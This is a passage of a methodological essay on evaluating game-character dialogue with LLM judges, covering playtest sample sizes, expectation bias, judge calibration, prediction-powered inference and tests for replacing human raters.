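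Difficulty is harder to test with a language model agent. On about 120 levels from other browser games, Huang and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 cleared 67% within five attempts, while three people cleared 83%. With 20 attempts, the figures were 82% and 92%. A developer who tuned the levels until the agent could clear them easily would probably make them too easy for people.

*RuleSmith* (2026) shows the same gap in a strategy game whose two sides had been balanced using model players. Three people won 103 of 120 games against the models. When people played each other, one side won 32 of 60 games, which is close to even, but the 95% interval runs from 41% to 65%, so the game could still be noticeably unfair. All the human players had also helped to write the paper.

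### When the playtest is the weaker measure

Small playtests are still unreliable. The typical user study in Mian and colleagues' review had about 25 to 30 people, often students at one university, and the studies used questionnaires that can't be compared with one another. If 28 people each try both versions of a character, a standard test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if that difference is at least about 0.55 standard deviations. Detecting a difference of 0.2 would take about 200 people, or nearly 800 if each person tries only one version. A developer who adjusts a prompt every day can't be expected to run a playtest for each change, but a judge can score hundreds of lines in an afternoon.

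The comparison favours the judge less than it appears to. If the judge's scores correlate with players' enjoyment at only 0.33, even a very precisely measured difference between two prompts is weak evidence about which one players will enjoy more.

Players' ratings are also biased, partly reflecting what they expected. Morabito and colleagues showed each user a page introducing a model, but sometimes gave them a different one. Before starting, people promised a better model than they got rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, while people promised a worse one rated theirs at 4.79. After three tasks, the gap had narrowed but not closed, although the introduction had made no detectable difference to the quality of the work. The change in people's opinions was associated with whether the model had met their expectations (coefficients of 0.47 and 0.50) and how much more capable they felt when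 using it (0.47 and 0.36).

A playtest can go wrong in the same way. If the invitation promises "the most realistic suspects ever made", players may mark Sarah down for an evasion they would have enjoyed in a game they knew nothing about. Behaviour logs are affected too, because the introductions also changed how people worded their messages and how many they sent. The team should give everyone the same plain description, not say which version is new, and ask players what they expect before they begin. When each person plays both versions, the first sets expectations for the second, so half the players should start with each version, as in the playtest of *The Interview*.

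Whether players' expectations count as an error depends on the decision. They are noise to a developer choosing between two prompts, and a judge given no description of the designs would avoid them. But a studio about to release the game also needs to know about their effect, because its customers will have seen the trailer.

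## Combining judge scores with a small human sample

A team that can't run a playtest for every change may still have a few dozen human ratings and thousands of judge scores, which it can combine in three ways. In screening, the judge picks out weak lines for people to read. In calibration, the team trains a small model on the human ratings to predict a person's rating from the judge's answers. In estimation, the team uses the human ratings to correct the judge's average score for a whole set of lines.

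### Screening: choosing what people read

Adjeisah, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion-Aware and Context-Grounded Dialogue Agents for Personalized Video Game Interactions*, used a judge for screening while building ChatNPC, a companion character that responds to the player's situation and mood. Its scores flagged poor replies for human review and did not count as final results. The judge's rubric, in shortened form, was:

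| Score | What the reply does |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | Ignores the player or contradicts the game |
| 3–4 | Misses the player's main point or misreads the situation |
| 5–6 | Answers the player and roughly fits the situation, but is generic or misses the mood |
| 7–8 | Uses the situation correctly and suits the mood, with small faults |
| 9–10 | Does all of this precisely and stays in character |

The rubric does not distinguish a 7 from an 8, so the scale effectively has five levels. The prompt also includes instructions to give an ordinary acceptable reply a 5 or 6 and to give no credit for length or enthusiasm alone.

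Adjeisah and colleagues ran the judge at temperatures of 0.5 and 0.7 "to ensure score determinism", but neither setting makes scores repeatable. If the judge has a 55% chance of giving a reply a 4 and a 45% chance of giving it a 5 at temperature 1, two runs would disagree 48% of the time at 0.5 and 49% at 0.7. If the team reviews every reply scored below 5, whether it reviews this one depends largely on chance.

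The judge, Llama 2 13B, was also one of the baselines and wrote the candidate replies that people reviewed, so it could have favored its own output. Adjeisah and colleagues nevertheless describe it as distinct from every system they evaluated. People rated two replies to each of 2,512 player lines, but the paper does not report how well the judge agreed with those ratings, so we can't tell how many weak replies it missed.

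An editor who reads only the flagged lines won't find the weak lines the judge missed. Suppose 100 of 1,000 lines are weak, and the judge flags 150 lines, including 70 of the weak ones. The editor has far less to read, but 30 weak lines reach the game. To detect this, the editor has to read a random sample of the unflagged lines. Even if 100 sampled lines are all good, up to 3% of the 850 unflagged lines, or about 25, could still be weak.

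ChatNPC's user study can't fill the gap. Eighteen people answered a questionnaire after a session, and 70 of their 72 answers were in the top two of five options. They had no other version to compare it with. They also seem to be the same 18 people who had reviewed and edited the replies, since Adjeisah and colleagues refer to one demographic profile for both groups.

### Calibration: predicting each person's rating

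Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-RUBRIC*, trained a small neural network to correct a judge. The method has five steps:

1. The judge answers nine multiple-choice questions about a conversation, each in a separate prompt. One asks how satisfied the user would be, from 1 to 4. The others cover qualities such as naturalness and conciseness.
2. A script records the probability of every possible answer, not just the likeliest one.
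3. All these probabilities go into the network. Some of its weights apply to every rater and others to a single rater, so it can learn that one person rarely gives a 4 or cares more than others about brevity.
4. The network trains on people's answers to all nine questions, and then on their satisfaction ratings alone.
5. For a new conversation, the network estimates how likely a particular rater is to choose each score. The mean of these scores, weighted by probability, is the predicted rating.

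The conversations were about Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. For training, 24 raters gave 741 ratings to 250 conversations with simulated users. For the test, 13 of those raters held 223 conversations themselves and rated their own, so the test ratings came from users and not from readers. The table shows the root-mean-square error, a typical size of error that gives large misses extra weight, and the Pearson correlation with the users' ratings:

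| Method | Error | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's likeliest answer | 1.186 | 0.106 |
| Mean of the judge's probabilities | 0.901 | 0.143 |
| The same average rating for every conversation | 0.82 | – |
| Network with the satisfaction question only | 0.784 | 0.211 |
| Network with all nine questions | 0.422 | 0.350 |

The uncalibrated judge did worse than a constant guess, and the full network cut the judge's error by more than half. But the two figures in the last row are hard to reconcile. If a constant guess has an error of 0.82, the standard deviation of the ratings is probably about 0.82. Predictions that correlate with the ratings at 0.35 should then have an error of at least 0.82 × √(1 − 0.35²) = 0.77.

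One possible explanation is that the correlation is an average over individual raters, although Hashemi and colleagues do not describe it that way. Much of the improvement could then come from learning which raters are strict. Removing the weights for individual raters did raise the error to 0.601, more than removing any other part of the training did. Knowing that a rater is strict helps predict that rater's score but doesn't help a developer choose between two lines.

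The judge, GPT-3.5, is out of date, and few small teams have 741 ratings. With 50 ratings, a team could fit a straight line to predict human scores from the judge's scores. At a correlation of 0.66, the typical error would still be 75% of the ratings' standard deviation, which is too much for decisions about single lines of dialogue. Hashemi and colleagues also warn that calibration may fail once people write texts to score well. A team that keeps revising Sarah's prompt until the predicted rating rises therefore needs new human ratings for the revised version.

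### Estimation: correcting the judge's average

A team comparing prompts needs the average quality of many lines, not a prediction for each one. Prediction-powered inference estimates what people's average rating would be if they had rated every line:

estimate = judge's mean over all lines + mean of (human score − judge's score) over the lines people scored

Suppose a judge scores 1,000 lines and gives them an average of 3.30. People score another 50 lines, chosen at random from the same source, and give them an average of 2.90. The judge's average for those 50 lines is 3.20, which is 0.30 too high. Subtracting this error from the judge's average for the 1,000 lines gives an estimated human average of 3.30 − 0.30 = 3.00. This is higher than 2.90 because the judge scored the 50 lines slightly lower than the 1,000.

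A poor judge can make this estimate less precise than the human ratings alone. If the judge's scores vary as much as the human ones and the correlation is only 0.3, the variance rises by 40%. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, therefore add a weight λ:

estimate = human mean + λ × (judge's mean over all lines − judge's mean over the lines people scored)

The formula is the original one when λ is 1 and uses only the human ratings when λ is 0. The best value depends on how closely the judge's scores track human scores, and the team can calculate it from the scored lines. In the example, if the standard deviation is 0.8 for human scores and 0.6 for the judge's, and the correlation between them is 0.66, the best λ is 0.84. The estimate becomes 2.90 + 0.84 × 0.10 = 2.98, with a standard error of 0.087, compared with 0.113 for the human ratings alone.

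More judge scores help only up to a point. With an unlimited number, the judge's overall mean is known exactly, and the only uncertainty comes from the n lines that people scored. If σ_h and σ_j are the standard deviations of the human and judge scores and r is their correlation, the variance of the estimate is:

(σ_h² − 2λrσ_hσ_j + λ²σ_j²) / n

This is smallest when λ = rσ_h/σ_j, which gives σ_h²(1 − r²)/n. The human ratings alone have a variance of σ_h²/n, so the judge can at best multiply the variance by 1 − r². This is equivalent to having 1/(1 − r²) times as many human ratings:

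| Correlation between judge and people | What 50 human ratings are worth |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | 55 |
| 0.50 | 67 |
| 0.66 | 89 |
| 0.80 | 139 |
| 0.90 | 263 |

The value of 0.66 comes from the negotiation study. The 95% interval was 0.34 to 0.84, so 50 ratings could be worth anywhere from 57 to 170. The saving is still useful. A team would need about 250 human ratings per prompt without a judge, and about 140 with one, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 between two prompts.

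Each prompt needs its own human sample, because the judge may score one prompt's lines 0.30 too high and the other's accurately. The lines that people score must also be a random sample, so a team can't reuse the lines it flagged in screening. Suppose the judge's scores and people's scores both average 3.00 over all lines, with equal spread and a correlation of 0.66. If the judge's scores for the flagged lines average 2.00, people's scores for them will average about 2.34. The unweighted formula would add the 0.34 difference to the judge's overall average and return 3.34, when the correct average is 3.00.

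### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that, for yes-or-no scores, no unbiased method can beat the factor of 1/(1 − r²) if people score a simple random sample. They also proved that this factor is at most 2 if the judge agrees with the correct verdicts at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds.

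Suppose careful human readers find that 90% of Sarah's lines keep her secret. If the judge agrees with those readers on 85% of lines, it makes more errors than the dialogue model, so the condition holds and 50 human verdicts combined with the judge's scores are worth at most 100 human verdicts alone. If the judge agrees on 95% of lines, it makes half as many errors as the dialogue model, and the limit rises from a factor of 2 to a factor of 4. Checking whether a line reveals a secret is probably easier than writing a good evasive line, so a game developer could sometimes exceed a factor of 2. Dorner and colleagues list tasks where checking is easier than writing as an exception, and add that sampling different kinds of items separately may help a little.

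These limits are best cases. In the paper's tests on MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as judge, the factor stayed below 2 for every model. The paper also cites applied studies in which the gain rarely exceeded 50%.

High agreement between the judge and people doesn't guarantee that using the judge reduces the number of human labels needed. If people pass 95% of lines and the judge passes a random 95%, they agree on about 90% of lines, but their verdicts are uncorrelated, so the judge's verdicts don't improve the estimate.

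### Tests for replacing raters

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test for whether a team can stop collecting such human ratings altogether. The test requires at least three raters and 50 to 100 items. It leaves out one rater at a time and checks whether the judge or that rater comes closer to the other raters on each item. The judge passes if it does as well as at least half of the raters, with a small allowance because it is cheaper. With an ordinary prompt, none of six models from 2024 passed on MT-Bench conversations.

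That test needs the same raters to score many of the same items. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a sample of items with three human ratings each, replaces one rating per item with the judge's, and recalculates the agreement. By default, disagreement may grow by at most a tenth. If the human raters' agreement is 0.60 on Krippendorff's alpha, it has to stay above 0.56 after the replacement, with allowance for sampling error.

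Omar and colleagues tested 18 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra, on 20 datasets. The judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset. The number rose to 95 when each judge could use its best prompt, but that count is generous because each judge had up to five attempts. Every judge passed the test for sentiment in restaurant reviews, and none passed it for persuasiveness, so a team has to run the test on its own dialogue.

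About 100 items are often enough for the test. Omar and colleagues recommend it only when agreement among raters is at least 0.2, because in simulations a judge that answered at random could pass when agreement was below 0.1. A judge that passes follows the tastes most raters share, but it may still misjudge lines for a smaller group with different tastes.

Neither test can use players' ratings of their own sessions, because both tests need several people to rate the same item and each conversation with Sarah has only one player. Anyone else who rates the conversation has only read the recording.

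### What to report

According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most evaluations still treat the judge's verdicts as the truth or adjust them by rules of thumb. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends stating whether the scores are raw or corrected, how many human ratings the correction used and whether several systems shared the same correction. A report should also state which sources of random variation its confidence interval covers. The interval in the example above, 2.81 to 3.15, covers variation from the choice of lines but not from the choice of raters.

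For yes-or-no verdicts, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) also recommends a corrected estimate with a confidence interval. A standard correction uses the judge's two error rates. Suppose the judge passes 80% of all lines, and a human sample shows that it passes 95% of good lines and 30% of bad ones. The corrected estimate of the share of good lines is then (0.80 − 0.30)/(0.95 − 0.30) = 77%. Readers need to see both rates because if they were nearly equal, the denominator would be close to zero and a small error in either one would change the estimate greatly.

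*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) presents a method that needs no human ratings. The method combines several imperfect measurements and assumes that their errors are independent once the statistical model accounts for the true answer and features such as the item's difficulty. Judges that all overrate long replies would violate this assumption unless the model also accounted for length.

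### Choosing the right people

Screening, calibration and estimation all require a human sample that measures the quality the team cares about. With 50 readers' ratings, prediction-powered inference gives a more precise estimate of what readers think, but it doesn't estimate what players think, because players experience the delays and don't know the solution. The team needs ratings from players to make claims about play.

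Players usually rate a whole session, so the judge has to score whole sessions too, including many that no player rated. For example, a team could log 2,000 sessions from a released game and ask 50 randomly chosen players for ratings. If many don't reply, those who do may not be representative.

A prototype seldom has extra sessions for the judge to score. Figueiredo and Elumeze had ten players and 240 replies to scripted inputs, but they couldn't have combined the two sets of data this way because the scripted inputs were not a random sample of what players ask.

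Even with enough sessions, the gain may be small. If the judge's scores correlate with players' enjoyment at 0.33, as in the earlier hypothetical calculation, adding all 2,000 judge scores to 50 players' ratings improves precision about as much as recruiting six more players would.
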